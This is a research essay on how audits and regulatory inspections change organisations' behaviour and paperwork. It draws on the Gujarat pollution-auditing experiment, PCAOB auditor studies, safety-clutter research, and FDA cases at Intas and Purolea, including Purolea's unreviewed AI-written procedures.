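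The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, unannounced, to test how honest the existing system was. Auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% just below it, but the colleges found 59% of factories over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as legal, while the colleges found that 56% were.

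Some auditors probably never took the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years. They could lose their certificates for false reports, and they filed their results in a standard format. Someone reading those reports would have thought the system was working, and would have needed a second measurement to find out otherwise.

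For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had an engineering college repeat 20% of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the college would repeat.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

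False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many of them stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment,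 it had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten. Deterrence theory would predict such cuts in pollution once accurate readings reach a regulator willing to act on them.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. The higher fee alone was probably not enough. It added about 21,000 rupees to the auditor's income, but measuring honestly added about 26,000 to the auditor's costs, and an auditor whose work nobody checked could have kept the extra fee without measuring honestly.

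American companies also pay their own auditors. When Congress was reforming auditing in 2002, three former SEC chairmen recommended requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. Gujarat had such a rule, and its auditors still filed false readings. Rotation may work better in the United States, where auditors have more to fear from lawsuits and lost reputation, but the Gujarat result is a reason not to rely on it alone. The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer pays its outside evaluators.

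Repeating the measurement is harder to copy in financial auditing. A factory's waste pipe is still running ten days after the audit, so a second team can sample it, and a regulator can buy a drug from a pharmacy and test it. But nobody can repeat last December's stock count. A PCAOB inspector who reads the file on that count is checking a record, much like the official in Gujarat who read the auditors' reports, while the college staff at the waste pipe took a new measurement.

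### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

The same researchers also worked with the regulator on its own factory inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report an experiment that doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, but compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Inspectors found more extreme violators when they chose which plants to visit than when visits were assigned at random. The researchers estimate that the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the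 model, since no group of plants received only random visits. The researchers still describe the regulator's information on pollution as poor and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random inspections seem to have worked much better in California than in Gujarat. One reason may be that the Californian comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection before the study matched them, so a single visit was a large change. In Gujarat, the regulator had inspected nearly four in five of the factories in the auditing experiment during the previous year, and managers at a factory already inspected may have learned little from another visit. Pollution equipment may also cost more than fixing a workplace hazard, in which case a visit without a serious penalty would change less.

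The Gujarat result strengthens the main objection to Aobdia's call for more random inspection, that inspectors would spend time on sound audits. But targeting has its own drawback in auditing, because an auditor with several clients can move hours from a client that inspectors will probably ignore to one they will probably choose. A factory manager who expects no inspection can neglect only that factory.

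### Students in the auditor's position

In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar tested that possibility on undergraduates. She recruited 105 and analysed the decisions of the 96 who later showed that they understood the main penalty. She called the students "verifiers" of "assets" and never mentioned audits, to keep their opinions of accountants from affecting the results.

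In each of 20 rounds, a participant checked two assets. Each asset had a high or low value, and a low value represented accounts with a serious error. The riskier asset had a 40% chance of a low value and the safer one 20%. Participants bought at least one unit of effort for each asset, but no more than six in total. More effort made them more likely to detect a low value. They then received a signal and reported each asset as high or low.

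Reporting a low value cost 500 points, representing an argument with a client. Wrongly reporting a high value cost 6,000 points if it came to light, which happened half the time. Since a low signal was right 90% of the time, the expected cost of ignoring one was

0.9 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 2,700 points

A participant who ignored such a warning was therefore taking a bad gamble to save 500 points.

About half the participants also faced inspections. In any round, the riskier asset had a 47.5% chance of inspection and the safer one 2.5%. Inspectors fined participants up to 150 points for low effort, and participants knew that the experimenter would read out everyone's fines at the end. The fines were too small to change the most profitable strategy, which in both groups was to spend three units on each asset and believe the signal.

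These are the raw averages:

| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the riskier client | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Effort on the safer client | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Warnings ignored, riskier client | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Warnings ignored, safer client | 8.8% | 14.2% |

Inspections clearly increased effort on the riskier client, while the small drop for the safer one could easily be chance. It is less certain that inspections led to worse decisions about the safer client. After statistical adjustment, participants ignored 15.1% of warnings about that client with inspections and 7.3% without. If inspections had no effect, a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time. A preliminary version with 44 participants found a larger gap, 19.3% against 2.4%, which makes the result more credible.

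In the raw figures, both groups ignored about 10% of warnings on a simple average across the two clients. Inspections may therefore have moved bad decisions from the client that inspectors watched to the one they did not, without changing the total much.

Bhaskar attributes the bad decisions to anxiety. She argues that worry about inspection fixes people's attention on the client that inspectors are likely to choose, and they use cruder rules for the other client. Participants who felt more pressure over the riskier client did report more anxiety, and the more anxious participants ignored more warnings. But the inspected group was not significantly more anxious overall than the other group. Bhaskar measured anxiety with a single question after the last round, so some participants may have felt more nervous because they knew they had played badly.

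Scarce time may matter more than anxiety. In another preliminary study, with 42 participants, Bhaskar raised the limit on total effort from six units to seven. Inspections then no longer harmed decisions about the safer client, and no longer raised effort more for the riskier client than for the safer one. If auditors behave the same way, an audit firm could avoid some of the damage by adding people to its teams in the busy season. Real auditors have training, colleagues and reviewers that the students lacked, and they can seldom predict an inspection with near 95% confidence. The experiment shows that targeted inspection can do this kind of harm, but the effect in a real firm could be much larger or smaller.

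### Why the experiments leave out the paperwork

Injuries fell in the Californian study, and pollution fell after the auditing reform in Gujarat. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that organisations respond to inspectors only by producing records. But the firms may also have added paperwork, and neither study measured the time spent on records.

Cost is part of the reason. *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014) describes Levine, Toffel and Johnson's plan for a much larger federal study of about 29,000 workplaces. They expected it to cost only about $153,000 because government agencies and others already collected the data on injuries, compliance and business survival. Nobody routinely collects data on the hours factories spend filling in forms, so researchers would have to ask for time sheets or watch people work at thousands of sites.

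Researchers who study outcomes also have good reason to avoid the inspected organisation's records, as Levine and colleagues did with the injury logs. The Gujarat experiment centred on records, but Duflo and colleagues measured whether they were accurate, not how long they took to produce.

Bhaskar's laboratory experiment left out documentation to simplify the task. Participants chose a single amount of effort, all of which went into examining the asset, so they could not satisfy an inspector with paperwork. Yet by her summary of earlier research, about 84% of PCAOB deficiencies did not involve a misstatement, and these include failures to document work as well as failures to evaluate it. She also cites experiments by Stefaniak and colleagues (2017) and by Winn (2019) in which auditors planned more effort for clients with a higher risk of inspection, though some of that effort may have been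 for documentation.

Her design would need only a modest change to cover documentation. Participants could divide their effort between examining an asset and writing a report on it, and inspectors could fine them based on the report alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that effort would move from the asset to the report. In a second version, inspectors would sometimes re-examine the asset, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and the experimenter could measure how often they must do so before effort moves back to the asset.

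## What inspected staff report, and who does the paperwork

Researchers who measure restatements, recalls and injuries learn little about how people spend their days after a finding. The staff who respond to inspectors know more. Several research teams have questioned auditors, and others have studied paperwork among construction and water-utility workers.

### What auditors say about inspection

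*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews, collected between 2012 and 2017 from auditors of various ranks and firms. The auditors thought inspections had improved audits, but they also described excessive documentation and a box-ticking approach that left less room for critical thinking. Passing an inspection had become so important that firms adopted what the researchers call "functionally stupid" work practices.

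Inspection can both improve an audit and add unnecessary paperwork to it. A team might test a control that it skipped last year, then spend a day describing the test in more detail than anyone needs. Interviews can't show which effect is larger, because people rarely know how many hours they spent on each.

The loss of critical thinking may matter more than the lost hours. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, documentation harms an audit by taking time from testing, but Westermann and colleagues' respondents described a change in how auditors think while they test. An auditor working down a checklist may complete every item without asking whether something missing from the list matters more. Some respondents also believed that firms now valued the audit process over technical accounting, so that being a good auditor had come at the expense of being a good accountant. An auditor who documents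 every step but misreads the accounting rule can still approve a wrong figure.

Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019), in *U.S. Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, interviewed 20 experienced auditors, who said that wanting a "clean" inspection report had substantially changed audit procedures and quality control. The researchers concluded that auditors complied because they feared enforcement, not because they shared the PCAOB's view of audit quality. This fits deterrence theory better than the idea that auditors learn from findings. Auditors who comply without agreeing may still catch errors, but they have little reason to improve work that inspectors can't see.

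One auditor gives a more hopeful account in CAalley's *Audit Quality Is More Complex Than One Board's Inspection Data*. The finding stung, but the team went well beyond rewriting the file and gathered more evidence, which supported the original opinion. It also applied the lessons to later audits. However, the auditor tells this story while arguing that audit quality is extremely high, and a team whose opinion had proved unsupported would be less likely to write about it.

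All these people were describing an organisation that judges them. Auditors have an obvious reason to call inspectors pedantic, because if most findings concern paperwork, the criticised audits were sound. Some of the disagreement may be sincere. Westermann and colleagues found that inspectors start from the PCAOB's standards and auditors from their own firm's methodology, so an auditor may see a formality where an inspector sees a missing test. Inspectors have the opposite bias, since they would like to think their work improves audits.

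The interviews are most believable where auditors admit something unflattering, such as ticking boxes without thinking. KPMG's conduct also supports what they say about the pressure to pass. According to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, the firm had done disastrously in inspections when it hired a PCAOB inspector named Sweet, raising his pay from about $240,000 to $525,000. Sweet later testified that his bosses soon made clear they expected him to tell them in advance which audits the PCAOB would inspect. This was an extreme case, and it doesn't show how ordinary audit teams respond to routine findings.

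### Audit reports written to look alike

Since 2019, auditors of large companies listed in the United States have had to describe the most challenging parts of each audit in their public report. The PCAOB calls these parts "critical audit matters" and wanted the descriptions to replace boilerplate with information specific to the company. For *Old Institutions, New Report*, Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms asked 30 partners, directors and senior managers in the second half of 2020 how they had put the rule into practice.

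Almost all of them (97%) tried to avoid being an outlier. They compared the number, topics and wording of their critical audit matters with those of other audits, and 76% regarded reporting none as taboo. One partner recalled an audit that could reasonably have had none, but the team disclosed one "to just stay out of the crosshairs of the PCAOB". When a partner at a smaller firm decided to report none, the client's managers suggested adding one so that inspectors wouldn't pick the audit, but the partner refused.

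Fear of inspectors was only part of the reason. In March 2019 the PCAOB had said in guidance that it expected at least one critical audit matter in most audits, so a report with none was unusual by its own account. Clients didn't want to stand out either. 90% of the interviewees tried not to reveal anything the company had not already disclosed, which limited how much investors could learn.

These short passages could take a lot of work. One team started with close to 60 candidates, looked further at about 15 and reported two. Firms supplied a spreadsheet for assessing each candidate against the PCAOB's criteria. A partner in one firm's national office said that many teams knew the answer without the spreadsheet and could have started writing, but the firm wanted them to document every step the standard required. Such a record may occasionally reveal a matter the team had overlooked, but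 for a team that already knew the answer, it mainly showed that they had followed the steps.

The typical interviewee reported more consultation within the firm and more communication with the client, but no change in the audit evidence, the use of specialists, the hours or the fees. Firms wrote more about the audit without changing it much. A few interviewees disagreed, including a national-office partner who thought that auditors paid more attention to their procedures once they had to describe them in public. The rule was meant to inform investors, not to improve testing, so the lack of change in testing is not damning. But it seems to have done poorly at informing investors too, since 52% of the interviewees doubted that it made audit reports more useful.

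Griffith and colleagues recruited partly through the firms' own research contacts, and two of the three researchers had financial support linked to Deloitte or Ernst & Young. These ties don't easily explain a result that makes the firms look timid. A more important limitation is that the auditors were responding to a new rule and the prospect of inspection, and few had yet received a finding about a critical audit matter. The study is therefore better evidence of how firms act in anticipation of inspection than of how they respond to criticism.

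### Consulting the national office

A large audit firm's national office is a group of technical experts whom audit teams consult on difficult questions. Sherwood, Minutti-Meza and Zimmerman (2024), in *Auditors' National Office Consultations*, interviewed 15 people who lead audits and analysed PCAOB data on 3,098 inspected audits from 2006 to 2018. The interviewees valued the experts' knowledge and the firm's backing if a decision was later challenged in an inspection or after a restatement. But they found the process increasingly formulaic, and partly blamed regulatory oversight.

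Each firm has a list of topics on which teams must consult. The interviewees said that firms had added many topics and removed few, if any. They also distinguished formal consultations, which require a written memo and the national office's sign-off, from informal ones, such as a quick call for general guidance, which leave no such record. Firms forbid teams to cite informal consultations in support of their opinion. Inspectors can therefore easily find a compulsory memo about something the team already understood, but may see no trace of a conversation that changed an auditor's mind.

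Formal consultations took place in 73% of the inspected audits. National-office staff charged an average of 32 hours to an audit, out of a total of about 5,200. Audits on which they spent more hours were somewhat less likely to receive a Part I finding, but no less likely to end in a restatement. The evidence for the link with findings is weak, because chance alone would produce one at least that strong up to 10% of the time, and Sherwood and colleagues tested several relationships, which makes a chance result more likely.

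If the link is real, it suggests that consultation helps an audit pass inspection more than it makes the accounts accurate. Some interviewees thought so too. But restatements are so rare that a modest improvement in accuracy could easily go undetected, even in 3,000 audits.

### Safety clutter

The growing list of compulsory consultations resembles safety clutter, the tasks that take up construction workers' time without making them safer. In earlier research, Rae found that this clutter builds up when organisations duplicate an activity, extend it to jobs where the risk is absent, or specify it in more detail than the job needs.

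Organisations seldom ask whether a new activity will work before they add it. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a news article from the safety-software vendor myosh, cites researchers who report that none of the organisations they studied demanded evidence for additions. Removing an activity was harder. A manager who drops a form may have to explain the decision after the next accident, but is unlikely to be blamed for keeping a form that does nothing.

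Clutter also builds up when the work changes and the paperwork stays the same. In the construction study that AIHS summarised, a safety coordinator described a generic, outdated policy that "does not match what we actually do now". An inspector who compared the policy with the work would rightly report the mismatch. The best response might be to delete the policy, but a company that wants to look responsive is more likely to update it and train everyone in the new version.

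An Australian water utility has tried removing paperwork. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial that Logan Water and its contractor Downer began in 2019 to examine five controls:

- **Hazard cards**, on which workers stop, think, act and review, wasted time, attention and credibility, and the trial's recommendation was to abandon them.
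- **Permits to work** were strongly associated with clutter but had their place.
- **Inductions** needed to lose their generic content.
- **Meetings before a job** needed the same treatment.
- **Method statements** could be simpler, so that reviews dealt only with important decisions about controlling hazards.

The hazard card closely resembles the "Take 5" form that the apprentice filled in while sitting in the truck, and its failure supports Provan's story. The finding on permits suggests that the general complaint about paperwork is too broad, since workers may resent two forms equally when only one of them is useless. But serious injuries are rare at any single utility, so a trial of this size is better at showing which forms people use in their decisions than which ones prevent accidents.

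Drug plants and airlines have less freedom to experiment, because the law requires many of their records. A plant that dropped part of a batch record to save time might be unable to trace a contaminated vial, and would probably receive a finding. Clutter can still build up around the required records, such as duplicate logs, extra approvals and retraining certificates. The construction and water studies plausibly explain how that would happen, but they don't estimate how much clutter there is in drug manufacturing or aviation.

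### The regulators' defence of documentation

Regulators reply that they can't check work that nobody recorded. The PCAOB titled one part of its explanation of the documentation standard "Audit Documentation Must Demonstrate That the Work was Done". The official text in the Federal Register (2004) defines documentation to include planning, procedures, evidence and conclusions. By that definition, much of the file is the audit's own evidence, and discarding it would weaken the audit.

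Memory is a poor substitute for written records. Goldman, Landes and Mayes, three accountants who wrote about common misconceptions, reported that auditors often relied on oral explanations instead, and so did the reviewers who checked their work. Many of those auditors had probably done what they said, but an inspector who accepted their word would also have to accept the word of an auditor who had skipped a test and described it convincingly.

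The regulators can also argue that box-ticking doesn't meet their standards. Suppose a company's finance director reviews the monthly accounts for anything unusual, and the auditor must find out whether that review works. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) advises that checking the director's signature provides "little or no evidence by itself". The auditor should normally examine how the director investigated significant differences and what they concluded. Judging that investigation requires someone who understands the accounts, not just a clerk who can confirm that a signature is there. PCAOB inspectors also interview the team about the areas they select, which should show whether the team can explain its own memo.

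It is harder to explain why auditors tick boxes when the standards require so much more. Inspectors may apply the standards more mechanically than one would expect from the text. Or firms with thousands of staff may find that a long checklist is the cheapest way to make sure nobody forgets anything. The interviews fit either explanation. Better-trained inspectors would help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

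The argument resumed in May 2026, when audit firms answered the PCAOB's request for views on its priorities. One of them, RSM (2026), urged inspectors to assess evidence and professional judgment instead of "focusing disproportionately on documentation formalities". It added that fear of inspection may deter firms from adopting new tools, and that AI is no use in an audit if people have to redo everything it does.

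The PCAOB's latest report on KPMG gives limited support to RSM's main complaint. The PCAOB (2026) put eight of the 64 audits it reviewed in Part I.A, mainly for deficient testing of controls, inventory and other assets. It put failures to retain documentation in the less serious Part I.B. Auditors may have done some of the tests faulted in Part I.A without recording them, but the PCAOB at least did not treat every lapse in record-keeping as a failed audit.

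EY (2026) credits inspections with significant improvements in audit quality, but it made more specific complaints. It says it stores a great deal of information solely because the PCAOB asks for it, and has received no questions about most of what it supplies. Inspectors may use information without asking about it, for example to choose which audits to review. Still, a regulator could easily find out which items its staff never open and stop requesting them.

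EY also objects to inspections between January and March, when auditors are finishing their work on companies whose financial year ends in December. The people who can best explain last year's audit are often those most needed on this year's, so an inspection in those months takes time from substantive work. EY also says that the PCAOB's criticisms of firm-wide quality control often don't match the root causes the firm finds. A firm might then carry out one remedy for the regulator and another for the problem as the firm sees it. EY gives no figures for any of this, and both letters are lobbying by firms that want a lighter burden, so they are weaker evidence than confidential interviews.

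Investors and other agencies also want the PCAOB to concentrate on what matters most, but they don't want gentler inspections. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac asked for more attention to fraud, complex valuations and managers' reviews of controls. An inspector has to understand a complex valuation to judge it, so this request would probably favour skill over checklists.

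The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) takes up the chair's proposal to make reviews of individual audits less central to inspections. Audit teams might then face fewer demands for records, but the firm's central staff would have to document the risks they identified, the controls they chose and how they monitored them. Those records would describe how the firm supervises its audits, so they would be less direct evidence of whether, for example, anyone counted the stock properly.

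### Who writes the records

If inspection findings shift documentation to staff who know less about the work, junior employees, compliance teams, contractors or offshore offices should work a larger share of the hours after a finding. Complaints about paperwork can't show that this happens, because specialists may be doing the paperwork themselves.

Aobdia's data on hours are the most direct evidence, and they weakly suggest the opposite, because partners' hours rose by a larger percentage than total hours after a finding. But the data don't show who did the additional writing, so junior staff could still have done most of it.

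People who know the audit well also write some of its most sensitive documents. Griffith and colleagues' interviewees said that senior managers or lead managers usually drafted the critical audit matters, which partners and the national office then revised. In Sherwood and colleagues' interviews, managers or directors usually handled the consultation memos, with occasional help from senior associates. Firms may treat routine records differently, and partners and managers may know little about who fills in the forms several levels below them. Gissel and Neely surveyed 78 junior auditors about their perceptions of staffing and the audit process, but such a survey can't replace a record of hours.

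Some firms have enlarged their central teams for audit quality, and PCAOB staff listed this among the reasons for better inspection results in 2024. This is a real change in staffing, probably prompted in part by earlier findings. It doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly, though, because a central expert may know far more than the audit team about pension accounting but far less about the client. That expert could spot a badly designed test and still miss that the warehouse manager's explanation makes no sense.

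The existence of offshore offices and consultants is weak evidence about the effect of inspection findings. RSM lists four offices in India and one in El Salvador, but it could have opened them for the lower wages alone, and the list doesn't show who tests and who formats. The Accountant describes a 30-page guide to PCAOB inspection and remediation from JGA, a consultancy that has worked with small and large firms around the world, so inspected firms evidently pay for help. But buying advice isn't the same as handing the records to someone who doesn't know the work, since a consultant who used to inspect audits may understand them better than the client does.

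Staffing problems can also cause findings. CFO Dive reported that when inspectors found more errors after the pandemic, some audit firms blamed resignations and competition for staff. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, replied that it was time for "solutions, not excuses". If the firms were even partly right, offices with many inexperienced staff would have received more findings. A researcher who compared offices at a single point in time could then wrongly conclude that the findings had caused the staffing problems.

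US regulations partly separate making drugs from checking them by requiring every plant to have a quality unit with authority to review production records and approve or reject batches. If that unit grew after a Form 483, the growth would be hard to interpret, because the new staff might test the drug or revise written procedures. Counting outside consultants would raise the same problem, since some redesign filling lines and others draft the reply to the FDA.

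The law also limits how much record-keeping a plant or an airline can delegate. A batch record must identify the people who performed and checked each significant step. Under FAA rules, the person who approves maintenance work must sign the entry and give a certificate number. A compliance writer may prepare the form but can't lawfully supply those signatures. The staffing hypothesis is therefore more plausible for replies to inspectors, procedures and training records than for the original record of the work. A mechanic could still hurriedly sign an entry that somebody else drafted.

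The ethnography of safety departments by Provan and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that administrative posts can stop serving their purpose. The safety professionals in the study often couldn't say what a task was for, and they had to defer to line managers' priorities. Their jobs fit the hypothesis, but the study doesn't show that an inspector's finding created them.

None of these studies connects a particular finding to a change in who keeps the records, so the claim that findings move documentation to low-context staff is plausible but unproved. The PCAOB could check part of it with data it already collects. The data Sherwood and colleagues used include team members' job titles and the hours they worked in each phase of an audit, including the period after the auditor has issued the report. Audit testing should be over by then, and much of the remaining work is completing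 the file. If junior employees' hours in that period rose after a finding, and did not rise on similar audits without one, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim. Work by contractors and offshore offices might not appear under the same job titles, so tracing it would require the firms' own time sheets.

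## Four investigated cases from drug manufacturing and aviation

Statistics and interviews seldom show how one organisation responded to a finding between the inspection and the next failure. Investigators who arrive after a serious failure can trace this, because they compare the organisation's files with what people did. Two of the four cases, Intas and Boeing, include responses to earlier findings. At Purolea, the paperwork came before the inspection. The fourth case concerns the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose failed safety case was not a response to an inspection.

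### Intas and the torn records

On 22 November 2022, FDA investigators began inspecting an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant near Ahmedabad, India. They found torn laboratory and production records in bags under a staircase, in a scrap room and on a truck about 150 metres from the plant. In its 36-page Form 483, the FDA (2022) described a "cascade of failure" in the plant's control of documents.

One laboratory officer admitted that he had torn up printouts when he heard that investigators were approaching, and had then poured acid on the pieces. He had been having trouble with the test that produced the printouts. A colleague reported him that afternoon, but six days later the laboratory's senior manager still had not opened an investigation. Another officer weighed samples from the same batches several times within about 45 minutes and did not report all the results.

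Some of the missing printouts would have shown that tests had gone wrong. An inspector who dismissed the gaps as clerical would have missed the problem with the testing.

Some of the complete records were wrong too. The laboratory checks that sterile areas are clean by counting the bacterial colonies that grow on sample plates. An analyst had recorded no growth for a swab from one of the most tightly controlled areas, and a second analyst had checked the result, but the investigators saw colonies on the plate. The record had been through both required checks, so only someone who looked at the plate could have found the error.

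Analysts also entered settings by hand in the software that measures impurities. When staff reprocessed one set of results consistently during the inspection, an impurity that had passed turned out to exceed its limit.

#### What earlier findings had changed

The FDA had found problems at the plant in 2016, 2019 and 2020, and each time left Intas to correct them voluntarily, according to the inspection history in ProPublica's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*. FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), the warning letter that followed the 2022 inspection, says that investigators had cited similar problems in 2019 and that Intas had proposed specific fixes.

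The plant had also investigated five cases of lost documents since August 2020. It blamed all five mainly on staff error and took no formal corrective action in four of them. The plant gave production staff awareness training and began to introduce electronic batch records. A 2018 review of production equipment had found weak access controls and missing audit trails, which are automatic logs of who changed a record and when. Four years later, the plant had no documents showing that it had fixed these problems.

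This history fits decoupling well. Staff in several departments broke Intas's written procedures on data integrity and good documentation. It fits deterrence theory too, because three rounds of findings had led to nothing worse than a request to correct the problems. The documents give little support to the multitask theory, since they contain no sign that record-keeping had taken time away from testing.

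#### The reply and the regulator's own demands

Intas replied on 27 December 2022, promising that a consultant would assess its data controls and audit its laboratories. It also revised procedures, trained its microbiologists and planned software upgrades. Most of these measures concerned records and rules, although the training could improve how analysts count colonies.

The FDA judged the reply inadequate on almost every point. Intas had promised new rules for adjusting impurity measurements, but not a review of those analysts had already adjusted. It had opened investigations into the colony counts but had not given the FDA the results. Above all, it had not explained why managers had failed to supervise the work.

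The FDA also demanded a great deal of documentation, including independent assessments of several systems, a list of laboratory and manufacturing hardware, and details of every user's access rights. A contractor who knew little about sterile drugs could have compiled the hardware list. But the FDA also asked for an independent review of every failed test result that the laboratory had thrown out over three years. If the laboratory could not show that its own mistake had caused a failure, the reviewers had to look for a fault in production. To do that properly, they had to understand the drug and how the plant made it.

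#### A halt in production

Intas also voluntarily shut the plant, a much larger change. The plant had supplied more than half of America's generic cisplatin and carboplatin, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*. Doctors use these two drugs to treat as many as 500,000 new cancer cases a year. In a survey published in June 2023, 93% of academic cancer centres were short of carboplatin and 70% were short of cisplatin. One practice in Virginia gave some patients with uterine cancer 60% of the best dose.

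The closure also cut supplies of methotrexate, another cancer drug. Intas's American subsidiary, Accord, had held 33% of the US market for the injectable form, according to *Methotrexate Scarcity Among Children’s Oncology Group Institutions*.

The inspection was not the only cause of the shortages. Fierce Pharma's *FDA commissioner heralds end to US shortfall of chemo drug cisplatin* also attributes them to manufacturers that had stopped making some products for economic reasons. Generic drug prices more than halved between 2016 and 2022, so few companies had reason to keep spare sterile production lines.

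Wang and colleagues found that the FDA's worst inspection grade made a shortage much less likely over the following year. Intas is a clear exception. One plant does not disprove an estimate based on many, but it shows that an average across plants can hide the effect on patients. If a hundred small plants become more reliable and one very large plant closes, most plants have fewer shortages while many more patients go without a drug.

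The FDA placed the plant on import alert on 1 June 2023 but exempted 25 products because of shortages. In a letter the next day, it required Intas to have an independent laboratory test every batch already in stock three times and an independent reviewer examine the records of each exempted batch. The reviewer's certificate could come up to 45 days after release (FDA, 2023). Intas also had to keep enough samples for the FDA to run its own tests.

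The repeat tests resemble the second measurements that engineering colleges made in the Gujarat pollution experiment, except that Duflo and colleagues chose the colleges, while Intas had to find the laboratory itself and tell the FDA about it. ProPublica reported that the FDA did not routinely test exempted drugs and that Intas would not name its consultants. A former official involved in the exemptions considered the safeguards strong, but some current and former inspectors objected that the arrangement relied on companies the FDA had banned partly for unreliable results.

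Intas resumed making cisplatin about a year after the inspection (Becker's Hospital Review, *Accord resumes making cancer drug cisplatin*). The FDA declared the cisplatin shortage over on 27 June 2024 (Healthcare Purchasing News, *FDA's Efforts Result in Cisplatin Supply Exceeding Demand*, 2024). Intas told ProPublica in 2025 that it had invested millions of dollars in upgrades and new staff and was "well on its way towards full remediation". But the plant was still under the import ban in November 2025. By then the FDA had cut the exemptions from 25 to seven. The FDA withdraws an exemption when a shortage is no longer a concern, so the cut doesn't show whether the plant had improved.

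#### Two more Intas plants

The FDA inspected a second Intas plant near Ahmedabad in May 2023. Workers there look for particles and other defects in filled vials and record how many they reject. If the number exceeds a limit, the plant has to investigate. The agency reported in a November warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), that workers had been altering the counts since 2021 to "avoid a deviation and investigation". At least nine of them had recorded identical numbers of defects.

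Requiring an investigation when a count is high is sensible, but it gives workers a reason not to report high counts. The FDA does not say whether they feared extra paperwork, blame from supervisors or a delay to the batch. The false counts mattered to patients, because Intas later found particles in samples it had kept and recalled several batches.

Intas disqualified all the inspectors in that area and moved them to secondary packaging, which it described as outside the FDA's manufacturing rules. The FDA pointed out that the rules cover packaging too. It also objected that Intas had not dealt with the managers who had failed to act. Replacing the workers would achieve little if their successors had the same supervisors and the same reasons to keep the counts low.

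A third plant, in Dehradun, kept electronic batch records. When the FDA inspected it in September 2025, investigators found that a quality assurance employee had asked the software vendor to change them. In one example from the FDA's March warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026), the vendor replaced the employee number in the field showing who had dispensed a material. The audit trail did not capture the change. Intas replied that the vendor had only corrected inaccuracies. That may be true, but without an audit trail entry an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from a falsification.

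Outside consultants had assessed the data-integrity risks of the Dehradun plant's software in 2024, and the FDA has now asked for evidence that the resulting corrections worked. Electronic records were also part of the first plant's response to losing paper records. They are harder to destroy than printouts, but they offer little protection if the people responsible for quality can have them changed from outside.

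Dehradun also shows that changing the work does not always solve the problem. Tablets there had repeatedly failed strength tests. Intas changed how it processed the batches and recalled some of them, but the failures continued. It then changed how it prepared samples for the test, arguing that the old method had not extracted all of the drug. If Intas is right, the tablets were better than the old results suggested, and correcting the test was substantive work. But some batches failed even under the new method, and the FDA asked why Intas had not noticed the flaw when it validated the old one.

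### Purolea and the AI-written procedures

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected the company over three days in October 2025. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter the FDA sent the following April, reported insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea had sold drugs without testing them for harmful microbes, had not adequately tested its ingredients, and had not checked batch records before release.

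Purolea told investigators that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. Nobody had adequately reviewed these documents. Investigators also pointed out that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably makes what it should. The company replied that it had not known this was a legal requirement and that the AI agent had never mentioned it.

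Purolea answered the Form 483, but the FDA found that the reply lacked supporting documents and adequate evidence of corrective action. Purolea stopped making drugs, a drastic change in the work. The FDA's requirement for the records applies only if the company resumes production. An authorised person in its quality unit must then review and approve anything an AI agent produces for those records. The FDA also asked how Purolea would verify the products still on sale.

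This is the closest of the four cases to the hypothesis about low-context staff, though it involves software rather than staff. The AI agent could write a procedure for a drug plant without being told that this one had insects in it. But Purolea used AI to meet the FDA's rules before the inspection, so the case doesn't show that inspection findings move documentation to people or software that lack knowledge of the work. AI also didn't cause most of the violations, since a company that bought its procedures from a template supplier could have had the same dirty building and untested ingredients.

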